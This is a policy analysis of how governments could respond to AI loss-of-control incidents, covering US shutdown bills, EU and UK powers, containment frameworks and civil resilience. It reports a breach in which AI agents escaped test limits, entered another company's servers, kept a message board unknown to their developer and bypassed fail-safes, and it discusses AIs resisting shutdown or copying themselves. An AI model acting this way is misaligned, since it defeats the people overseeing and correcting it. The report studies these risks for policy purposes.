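The Force's direct line to the president could speed up a decision, but its leaders all have other demanding jobs, and the White House formally established the group for only 120 days. Its mix of duties may also make companies less candid. Michael's committee, which companies can call for help, includes the head of the FTC, and Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing.

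The Justice Department has added its own task force, which coordinates investigations and serves as its main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a mandate centred on misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies. That mandate has little bearing on an AI agent acting without instructions.

Responsibility was already scattered before October. According to horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an executive order gave the National Security Council no role, while a separate memorandum assigned the national security adviser several documents to review. The vice president had no formal task in either, yet he and the treasury secretary questioned AI company chiefs about security in April. Even when senior officials are often involved, the government still needs to name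 one of them to lead.

### What NIST plans to change

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its core guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Part B would partly answer Grundy and Sadler's objection by giving responders a procedure for harm that involves no breach.

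NIST also plans to examine what AI systems should log and to bring together developers and evaluators of highly capable agents to discuss monitoring and containment. Workshop participants pointed out that investigators need records of prompts and outputs, but that those records may contain private information. The new guidance will have to address this conflict. NIST has set no deadlines for the planned work. Better guidance will help a lead agency do its job, but the government will still have to choose that agency.

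### A checklist for judging an arrangement

The checklist below works for any of the three options. The right-hand column applies it to the United States in early December 2026.

| Item | What a good arrangement has | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead agency | One named office that takes charge whatever the cause, under a written rule | The Force coordinates policy; its announcements name no commander for an emergency |
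| Deputy | Someone who can act alone if the lead is absent or has a conflict of interest | Michael is a vice chair, with no announced authority to act alone |
| Technical staff | People who can read an agent's logs and start work the same day | A small federal testing centre without a permanent head |
| Access to companies | Night-time contacts, and a right to see logs and question engineers | Voluntary, while Michael designs a reporting system |
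| Funding | Money for several years, plus a reserve for emergencies | $10 million a year for the centre; the Force's formal term is 120 days |
| Hours to first decision | A target that officials have met in a timed drill | No announced target |

The testing centre is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting there could get their warnings to the president sooner, but it could also tempt political staff to soften the centre's findings. The centre's experts should therefore keep a written record of the advice they give during an incident.

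The hours to first decision run from when any government office receives the alert, even in a public inbox, until someone with authority chooses a course of action. That choice may be to wait for more evidence until a fixed time. In the Medicare breach, Australia took more than 200 hours from the alert just to inform the people who could make a national decision. A government whose AI agents might do damage overnight needs to decide in fewer than ten hours. Any legal power it has to order a shutdown will be of little use if nobody reaches the person who holds that power.

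## Giving government the legal power to order a shutdown

The official who leads the response also needs legal authority to make a company act. As of early December 2026, the United States has no law designed to stop a dangerous AI, so its government has improvised. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company halted access to both, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The Institute for Law & AI considers this, in practice, an order to withdraw a model from the public. The Center for American Progress points out that an executive order issued ten days before the controls had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

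Export controls are a poor substitute for a shutdown power. They govern who may receive a technology, so they do little about an out-of-control agent inside an American company's own data centre. Several American politicians and one AI developer have therefore proposed specific shutdown powers.

### Seven choices for the drafter

A shutdown order is a legally binding instruction to restrict, suspend or switch off an AI system. Anyone drafting a law that gives government the power to issue one has to settle seven points.

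- *Coverage.* A threshold based on training cost or revenue tells companies in advance whether they must prepare. It can miss a cheap model with dangerous skills, and a threshold based on sales can miss a model that the developer uses only internally.
- *Trigger.* The power can depend on harm that has happened, harm that someone predicts, or behaviour such as resisting shutdown. Past harm is the easiest to prove, but an order may then come too late. Behaviour gives earlier warning and more false alarms.
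- *Decision-maker.* A minister is accountable to voters and may also hold a grudge against a company. An agency head probably knows more about AI but may hesitate to halt a product that millions of people use.
- *Court approval.* A judge who must approve the order first can prevent abuse. If the judge reviews it afterwards, officials can act within minutes, but a mistaken order does damage in the meantime.
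- *Lesser steps.* Officials might slow a model down, disable one of its abilities or block one customer. These steps cost less than a full shutdown, so officials can justify them on weaker evidence.
- *Duration.* A fixed expiry date forces officials to justify the order again. An open-ended order avoids the danger that a faulty model restarts because somebody missed a deadline.
- *Appeal.* The drafter must decide who hears the company's challenge, how soon, and whether the order stays in force until then.

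### Four American proposals compared

The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Anthropic has privately circulated its draft, the AEGIS Act, to lawmakers. The SAFE AI Act is so far an outline by three House members, and California's proposal is a set of recommendations to its legislature.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS Act | SAFE AI Act outline | California's recommendations |
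| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status, early December 2026 | In a House committee | Private draft; Anthropic has promised revisions | Sponsors are still drafting the bill | Not binding; the governor's staff have drafted legislation |
| Coverage | Systems with over $100 million of training compute, offered to outsiders by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them | The largest developers, by model size and by AI revenue or research spending | Frontier models | Large developers of advanced models |
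| Trigger | An incident has occurred: dangerous behaviour, 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | "Serious and immediate danger" | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The announcement names nobody | State officials |
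| Court approval first? | No | Yes | The announcement gives no rule | No |
| Lesser steps | Slowing, restricting or suspending the system | Press and legal summaries mention only halting a model | "Targeted" authority | The least restrictive step that removes the threat |
| Duration | No end date | No term in those summaries | The announcement gives no term | Until the imminent danger has passed |
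| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Presumably to a higher court | "Due process", without details | Court challenge, with a possible temporary injunction |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary would act through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself, then have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check compliance through audits or inspections. If the company asked for reconsideration, the order would stay in force, and the request would count as refused if the secretary did not respond within five days.

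The bill's penalties are weaker than they look. A company that defied an order could be fined $20 million a day, but one that earned $30 billion a year from AI would take in about $82 million a day. The fine also requires a hearing first, so in an emergency the bill's other remedy, a civil action brought by the attorney general, would probably matter more. The bill also exempts technical defects that the company fixes within 30 days, which is generous if the defect is in the shutdown mechanism.

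Under the AEGIS draft, a judge would decide whether to order a shutdown. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Every other federal agency would lose any power to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

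Anthropic may have changed its position since then. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that includes giving the government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

California has also changed course. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, while a draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required only disclosure, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that would require verified containment protocols and let the state order an immediate shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading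 AI Safety Standards* (2026).

The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the system, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Newsom said on 23 November that he wanted the legislature to pass the bill within 30 days, before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with legislators to turn the recommendations into law, so the idea could still be enacted if the legislature misses that deadline.

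The SAFE AI Act is harder to judge. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises emergency authority over dangerous models, but the sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text.

The Kill Switch Act has bipartisan sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise it will lapse in early January and someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a federal shutdown power will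 need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

Other bills are competing for those votes. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a bill that would let the commerce secretary restrict a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may proceed without her Republican co-author. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

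### Applying the triggers to the Hugging Face breach

Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was probably far below $100 million, so the breach would not have met the Kill Switch Act's harm threshold.

The bill's behavioural triggers fit much better. One is an AI pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Another is an AI changing its safety restrictions without permission, which arguably describes agents that got past limits on internet access. A third, concealment from monitors, would be harder to establish. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board, but that doesn't prove the agents were hiding it.

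Even so, Anadolu Agency concluded that the bill would not necessarily have applied to the incident. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. CISA's lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were plainly outside one. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the bill does not define "other structured testing". They could also point out that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders, while the research model mainly responsible for the breach was unreleased.

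Congress could fix the first problem by ending the exemption as soon as an AI affects anything outside the test, and the second by covering models that a developer uses internally. Even then, the order might have come too late, because the bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI had counted those days from the security alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the break-in. If it had counted from 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack, the deadline would have been 4 August. The report would have been due well before the break-in only if the count had started in late May, when unauthorised internet access was seen.

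AEGIS would have been much harder to use. Its financial threshold is ten times higher and it counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but the larger difference is that it concerns imminent harm. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no recently disclosed incident has caused damage on the scale of the threshold.

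Even so, Commerce could have asked a judge to consider what the agents might do next. Hugging Face supplies models to other companies, so a tampered model could have spread the damage widely. But Commerce would have had to show that more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, were foreseeable and imminent. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by the time OpenAI identified its agents, so a judge would probably have refused the request.

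California's proposal falls between them. It sets no threshold for deaths or damage. Officials would have had to show a serious risk of losing human control, and they would have had a fair argument for that while the agents were loose. They would also have had to show that OpenAI could not or would not contain the agents. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI did not know about the break-in, so it arguably could not have contained it. After 20 July, OpenAI was shutting the models down itself, so the case for an order would have been weak. Until its sponsors define "serious and immediate danger", the SAFE AI Act could be read as either allowing an order or not.

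These proposals rely on a single trigger for too wide a range of measures. A drafter could instead tie milder steps, such as pausing one kind of test, to behavioural triggers and reserve a full shutdown for imminent, severe harm.

### Abuse of emergency powers

The fear of abuse has a recent basis. Raul (2026), in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, describes how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow uses such as mass surveillance of Americans. Raul had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but even readers who reject parts of his argument can see the danger of letting one official shut down a company that the government dislikes. A statute could reduce the danger by requiring written findings and judicial review, but only if it also stopped officials from using improvised measures instead.

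The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws its limits from COVID-19. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them. These corrections came after governors had already used the powers, so Cato wants legislators to settle three limits before an AI emergency:

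- An objective trigger, such as a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved.
- A declaration that lapses unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- A fixed term and a closed list of powers, with fresh evidence and a new vote for each renewal.

Cato was writing mainly about governors' general emergency powers, which can reach a whole population. An order against one model is much narrower. Still, the Kill Switch Act as introduced fails all three tests, because the secretary needs no independent finding, Congress receives only a report, and the order has no end date. California's recommendations do better on duration, since the state would have to rescind an order once the imminent danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

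The 14-day vote is the least convincing of the three for orders against a single model. A legislature may be in recess, and its members are poorly placed to judge whether engineers have fixed a fault. A judge could instead renew the order on fresh evidence, with the legislature voting only on orders that last several months. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a 14-day rule would have required someone outside the executive to approve them.

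### Vague triggers and weaker incentives

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion and thinks misuse is more likely. He is largely right about speed. OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its tests after an alert inside its own network, and an official in Washington would have been slower. The power is most useful when a developer refuses to act, or when the order must also bind others. According to Al Bayan's Arabic-language account, *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California's report envisages containment protocols that developers arrange with their cloud providers. Independent testers would check that a model cannot resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

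A vague definition of loss of control makes the power to order a shutdown easier to misuse. The Kill Switch Act's definition, read literally, covers any goal that the developer did not intend, so a chatbot that flattered its users to keep them talking might qualify. The bill requires a proportionate response, which should rule out a shutdown for flattery, but a company would have to obey the order before contesting it. A tighter definition would require the AI to have passed a specific technical limit, affected an outside system or resisted an instruction to stop.

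Thierer also expects companies to stop improving once they meet the government's standard. This "false baseline" is a risk when companies can satisfy a requirement on paper. The objection is weaker when the law requires a working off switch, because inspectors can test the switch. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent bypassed several fail-safes and stopped only after manual intervention, so competition between companies has not yet produced reliable switches.

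Like the threat of lawsuits, a shutdown power may discourage companies from looking for incidents. The Kill Switch Act partly counters this by making voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines and by keeping companies' confidential submissions out of public records. A drafter could go further and let a company that reports early propose its own containment plan before officials impose one.

Thierer fears that the bill would put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not bind Chinese ones. Every covered company would have to pay to prepare for a shutdown, but only a company that received an order would suffer the largest loss, that of a model. Thierer also raises free speech, a concern that Reason says was partly why an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010 failed. The power to shut down one AI system threatens much less speech than a power over the internet,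 but millions of people may use that system to read and write. Congress could forbid orders based on the opinions a model expresses.

### Federal and state powers

Companies would prefer one set of federal rules to fifty state ones. Conflicting orders are also a danger. California might, for example, order a developer to shut down a model that a federal agency is using to defend its networks.

AEGIS would resolve this by overriding state laws on frontier AI. Hashim explains that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this could make blocking a model harder than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

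Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators in September not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise a federal minimum that states may exceed. The Kill Switch Act contains no clause overriding state safety laws, although it would exempt companies' submissions from state public-records laws.

For emergencies, a federal law that sets a minimum seems better than one that overrides state law, because a state could still act if the federal government failed to. The law should also require a state to notify the federal lead agency as soon as it issues an order, and give courts a fast way to settle conflicts between the two.

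### An order that is both fast and reviewable

Requiring a judge's approval need not take weeks, since federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. But somebody still has to prepare a case, and the break-in at Hugging Face lasted only three days. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order suggests a compromise, which might run as follows:

1. An authorised official names the model, states the finding in writing and orders the mildest step likely to work. The order lasts 72 hours.
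2. The developer carries it out, preserves the evidence and sends a list of every copy it knows to be running.
3. Technical experts from outside the company and the agency check the finding.
4. Before the 72 hours end, a judge hears both sides and confirms, narrows or cancels the order, for at most 14 days.
5. Each renewal requires new evidence, and the order sets out what the developer must show before restarting.

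The main weakness is that a mistaken or malicious order could do harm for the first 72 hours without any check. At the Kill Switch Act's minimum revenue of $500 million a year, a wrongful suspension would cost the company about $4 million in that time, and hospitals or banks that depended on the system could suffer more. Compensation for wrongful orders would reduce the company's loss, and backup systems would protect its customers.

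A bad shutdown law will show some signs of its flaws before a catastrophe. In a drill, officials may not know which office can sign an order, or inspectors may find copies of the AI system still running after the developer has reported that they stopped. Once the power is in use, a reviewer should look for renewals that only repeat the original evidence, and for full shutdown orders that don't explain why a milder step would fail.

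### European and British powers

The European Union already has the power to take a model off the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

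| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it reaches | General-purpose models on the EU market | Almost anything in the UK that the emergency requires |
| Trigger | Restriction must be "necessary and appropriate" | An emergency that threatens serious damage and has occurred or is about to |
| Who decides | European Commission | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short |
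| Lesser steps | Compliance or risk-reduction measures | Measures in proportion to the emergency |
| Duration | No fixed term | 30 days, and Parliament must approve within 7 days of receiving the regulations |
| Challenge | EU courts | UK courts |

The European power is better suited to a model that proves dangerous after release than to an agent that escapes overnight. The Commission can evaluate the model and hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting measures, and the article sets no emergency timetable. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model. Withdrawing a model from European customers would not stop copies running in the United States.

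Britain's Civil Contingencies Act contains no power written for AI shutdowns, but its definition of an emergency is broad enough to include an AI that disrupts electricity, communications or health services. Ministers could make regulations ordering a British data centre to disconnect a customer, provided they were satisfied that the need was urgent and that existing law might be too slow or too weak. The Act's time limits are close to those Cato recommends, and Parliament must vote even sooner than Cato proposes.

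The Act's breadth is also a weakness. It was not written with AI in mind, so officials would have to write the regulations during the emergency, without an agreed technical trigger or a list of companies that must have an off switch ready. The government relied on other laws during the COVID-19 pandemic, and ministers might hesitate again to use these powers against an AI that had not yet hurt anyone. Lawyers could draft template regulations in advance, with blanks for the name of the system and the data centre. The regulations would bind only people and machines within the UK, so ministers would have to ask the US government to act against a model running in Virginia.

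## Responding when an AI has spread beyond its developer

A shutdown order to a developer works only while the AI runs on machines that the developer controls. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents got into another company's servers, but OpenAI was still running the underlying models and could stop them. A model that had copied its weights to rented or stolen machines would keep running after its developer had shut down its own. Responders would then depend on other companies to stop it, and those companies might not know the model was on their equipment.

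### Who can act outside the developer

The roles in the table are inferences from what each party controls.

| Party | What it can do | Cost or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud firms | Find and suspend the accounts that are running the model, and keep their records | Innocent customers may lose service |
| Other chip owners, such as universities and small data centres | Search their machines and switch them off | There are many of them, and few have anyone to call at night |
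| Network operators | Block traffic to and from particular machines | A copy that is already running does not stop |
| Banks and payment firms | Freeze accounts that pay for computing, and trace the payments | A mistaken freeze can stop wages and rent |
| Foreign governments | Order any of these steps inside their own borders | They will want evidence that they can check |

Cloud firms are probably the best organizations to contact first, because they control large numbers of chips and already monitor how customers use them. Banks may be slower, but their payment records could reveal machines that nobody else has found.

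All of them need the developer to tell them what to look for, such as the size of the weight files and the hardware the model requires. A developer can prepare this description when it finishes training. The description is less useful if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, since thousands of people may be running copies lawfully.

### A framework for response and resilience

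Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers a framework for such emergencies. He defines loss of control narrowly, as a situation in which nobody controls the AI and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The framework's stages are detection, verification, response and recovery. He leaves the first two to other researchers and adds resilience, meaning preparation that makes response and recovery easier.

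If regaining control would be impossible, a response plan is no use, so he puts the effort into preventing that situation. Otherwise, the response depends on whether the AI is working against people. An incident is adversarial if an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental if people lose control for other reasons, such as when many AI agents react to one another faster than anyone can follow.

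Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that operators install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices plunge. When an incident is adversarial, officials need to escalate instead, authorising harsher steps one at a time and lifting each only after verifying that it is safe to do so. Gruetzemacher sorts both kinds of measure into three classes.

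| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Against an adversarial AI | In an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At most one facility | Closer monitoring; isolating the system; using another AI against it | Automatic kill switches; human approval of the AI's actions |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on data centres, networks or robots | Cutting network links; denying the AI compute; joint action with other countries | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; dividing up the national network |
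| 2 | Widespread shutdown, including power and factories | Accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential outcome | Shutdowns in several countries at once |

**Containment.** The response begins by cutting the AI off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to operate, listed here roughly from least to most collateral damage. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three, so planners should expect a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1.

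He reserves Class 2 for an imminent threat of human disempowerment. It would require extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level. He doubts that officials could become that confident quickly, and suggests that operators may need a rule to shut down by default if they can't reach anyone in charge. That seems too dangerous for a power grid, because a bad storm can also cut communications.

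He also proposes moving up a class roughly when the damage from the incident equals the damage that the containment would do. Suppose a network shutdown costs $10 billion. If officials wait to order it until the AI has done $10 billion of damage, the total cost is $20 billion, at most twice what it would have been with perfect foresight. But that limit holds only if the shutdown works immediately and costs the same whenever they order it. A spreading AI becomes harder to contain, so officials should count the damage they expect as well as the damage already done.

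**Threat neutralisation.** Containment can stop the harm without removing the AI. Responders have to remove it before they restore the networks, or the emergency may start again. After an accident, removal may only require switching off whatever let the agents coordinate, but it is much harder with an adversarial AI. The surest methods are to replace the affected network and computing equipment or to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely. Gruetzemacher thinks governments would probably take either step only after damage on a nearly existential scale.

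Speed is only one test of a good recovery. A government that restored power by giving one company permanent control of the grid might have fewer options in the next emergency.

One kind of resilience aims to ensure that people can still stop the AI. Robots might stop working unless a system under human control regularly renewed their permission to operate, and power stations might keep physical off switches that no software can override. The other kind lets people survive the containment measures. Leaders are more likely to cut a network if they know that people will still have food.

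Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable but says that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe. He expects strong resilience to deter an AI that is weighing its chances, although he concedes that an AI facing replacement might take large risks anyway.

He also acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are vague and that the framework barely covers coordination between countries. He does not explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversarial incident. Until they know which it is, they should probably assume it is adversarial, because resetting a circuit breaker too early could release an AI that is working against them. That assumption would slow the return to normal after some accidents.

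### RAND's study of drastic countermeasures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer assumes that the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, so even very destructive measures might be worth considering.

| Measure | What it would achieve | What it would destroy or risk | Vermeer's conclusion |
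| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Damage the electronics and power supply that the AI relies on | Power grids and telecommunications over huge areas; possible nuclear war | May not be viable |
| Global internet shutdown | Slow the AI's spread and hinder coordination between copies, without removing them | Finance, public safety, industrial control and much else | Very hard to carry out, and unlikely to be fully effective |
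| Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or delete it | Weaken or remove copies | Less damage to infrastructure, but people could lose control of the tools | Relatively more promising, but highly speculative |

Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a high-strength pulse would take 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Without setting one off, nobody can know how much equipment would fail. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. According to CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, such blasts can also damage or destroy satellites, which many governments rely on for backup communications.

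Shutting down the internet would take far more cooperation than the United States could count on at short notice. Most of the largest network operators are probably based abroad, and physically disconnecting the main exchange points would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Responders would also have to search for the remaining copies of the AI without using the internet.

An AI tool strong enough to defeat a rogue AI might need the same independence that made the rogue AI dangerous. But its operators could give it whole data centres to work with. Vermeer considers such tools for containment. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for removing an AI that responders have already contained, because the tools don't immediately cut off its power or networks.

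Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore extremely important. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the study before publication, relies on some of the same RAND research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The study does not show that smaller measures would fail, because Vermeer deliberately left out local steps such as cutting power to a data centre. He thinks these would probably be better wherever responders can identify the target.

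### What early action costs by comparison

Suppose isolating one data centre for a day costs $20 million and a national network shutdown costs $20 billion. On these invented figures, isolation is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing the shutdown.

An alarm at the developer may not meet even that low threshold. If the alarm has a 45% chance of being real, and only one real incident in 10,000 would spread far enough to require a shutdown, the chance that a shutdown is needed is 0.0045%. The developer should pause the task and investigate. Reliable evidence that a copy is running on someone else's machines would make that chance much higher.

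Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable AI has spread beyond its developer but still depends on a few machines that responders can find. Outside parties can do the most good for the least money during those hours. A government should therefore settle beforehand who will compensate a cloud firm for acting on a false alarm, because the firm's lawyers may otherwise spend that time discussing liability.

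### Keeping essential services running

Governments can also prepare for failures without knowing whether an AI, a hostile state or a faulty update will cause them. In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called cyber resilience "integral to advancing business continuity" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026).

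Manual fallback means being able to provide a service without its usual computers. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. A utility can do this only if it keeps manual controls and enough people who know how to use them. Both cost money every year and look wasteful until they are needed, so managers may cut them as they automate.

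Fallbacks would also make shutdowns safer. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if someone tampers with them. A hospital with such a device could lose its network because of a simple fault, so it needs paper records and staff who have practised using them.

Stockpiles give people more time to respond. The priorities are food, medicine, fuel for generators, and spare parts that take months to manufacture. The main costs are storage and waste, which planners can reduce by selling old stock before it expires. They should also check whether anyone can get the goods out when the warehouse's ordering system is down.

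Responders need printed contact lists and ways to communicate without the public internet, such as radio and satellite phones. A power company needs a way to check that a shutdown order is genuine. Officials and operators can agree on code words in person and practise calling back on a known number.

### Civil defence in Sweden and Taiwan

Sweden's system of "total defence" gives everyone living there between the ages of 16 and 70 a duty to help if war threatens. In 2024 the government sent a brochure to more than five million households, asking people to prepare to manage without outside help for at least a week. Sweden's central bank has also pressed for card payments for food, medicine and fuel to work offline.

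Households that store the recommended three litres of water per person per day for a week leave tankers free for hospitals and for people who couldn't prepare. Supplying that much to all of Sweden's 10.6 million people would take about 220 million litres, or more than 7,000 loads for a 30,000-litre tanker.

Taiwan puts more emphasis on keeping the island connected and supplied. In February 2023 both internet cables to its Matsu islands broke, leaving residents with very limited access for about seven weeks. The government has since expanded its microwave and satellite links. In 2024 President Lai Ching-te set up a committee on whole-of-society resilience, which covers civilian training, stockpiles, energy, medical care, and communications and financial networks. Fuel is a serious weakness because in 2025 Taiwan could store only about 11 days' supply of natural gas.

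Both countries are preparing mainly for an attack by a neighbour, during which friendly countries could still send supplies. An AI that disrupted shipping and payments worldwide would affect those suppliers too, so planners who adopt these approaches should allow for a longer wait for imports. Preparedness could also make ministers too willing to order a shutdown. The poorest households and people who rely on medical equipment would suffer first, so planners should measure their supplies separately from the national average.

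### Replacing weak cryptography before an attack

The US government is pushing to replace vulnerable cryptography, an example of hardening systems before an attack. Cryptography protects bank transfers, remote commands to power equipment and the messages officials would exchange in an emergency. On 2 December 2026, CISA, NSA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for rapid upgrades.

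They did not identify the affected cryptography. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that many people have confused these private disclosures with research that Anthropic published on 30 November. That research describes a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers consider the attack very far from practical (*AI Fear*, The Free Press Journal). Experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, but they still advise businesses to move quickly to newer algorithms (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

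The NSA gave more detailed instructions to the operators of classified and military systems. It told them to list where they use cryptography, prioritize hardware that is difficult to update, and make sure they can replace an algorithm quickly if it fails, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. They should also isolate and monitor anything they can't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A civilian bank received much less guidance. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the joint statement contains no specific timelines or technical requirements.

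The cost of switching to post-quantum cryptography depends heavily on the deadline. Suppose an organisation replaces a seventh of its equipment each year and buys only post-quantum equipment from January 2027. By the end of 2030, it will have replaced 57% on its normal schedule. A 2030 deadline would force it to replace the other 43% early, while a 2035 deadline would require no early replacements. The Free Press Journal says that an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but another press account still gives 2035. Britain's target for large organisations is 2035, with a plan ready by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

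Soghoian worries that a panicked upgrade could take important systems down. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, G7 Urge Post-Quantum Cryptography Action* describes an earlier recommendation by CISA and its G7 partners to move to post-quantum cryptography in phases, using routine equipment replacement. But NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. A later upgrade can't protect data they already have, so organisations should start with secrets that must be kept for decades.

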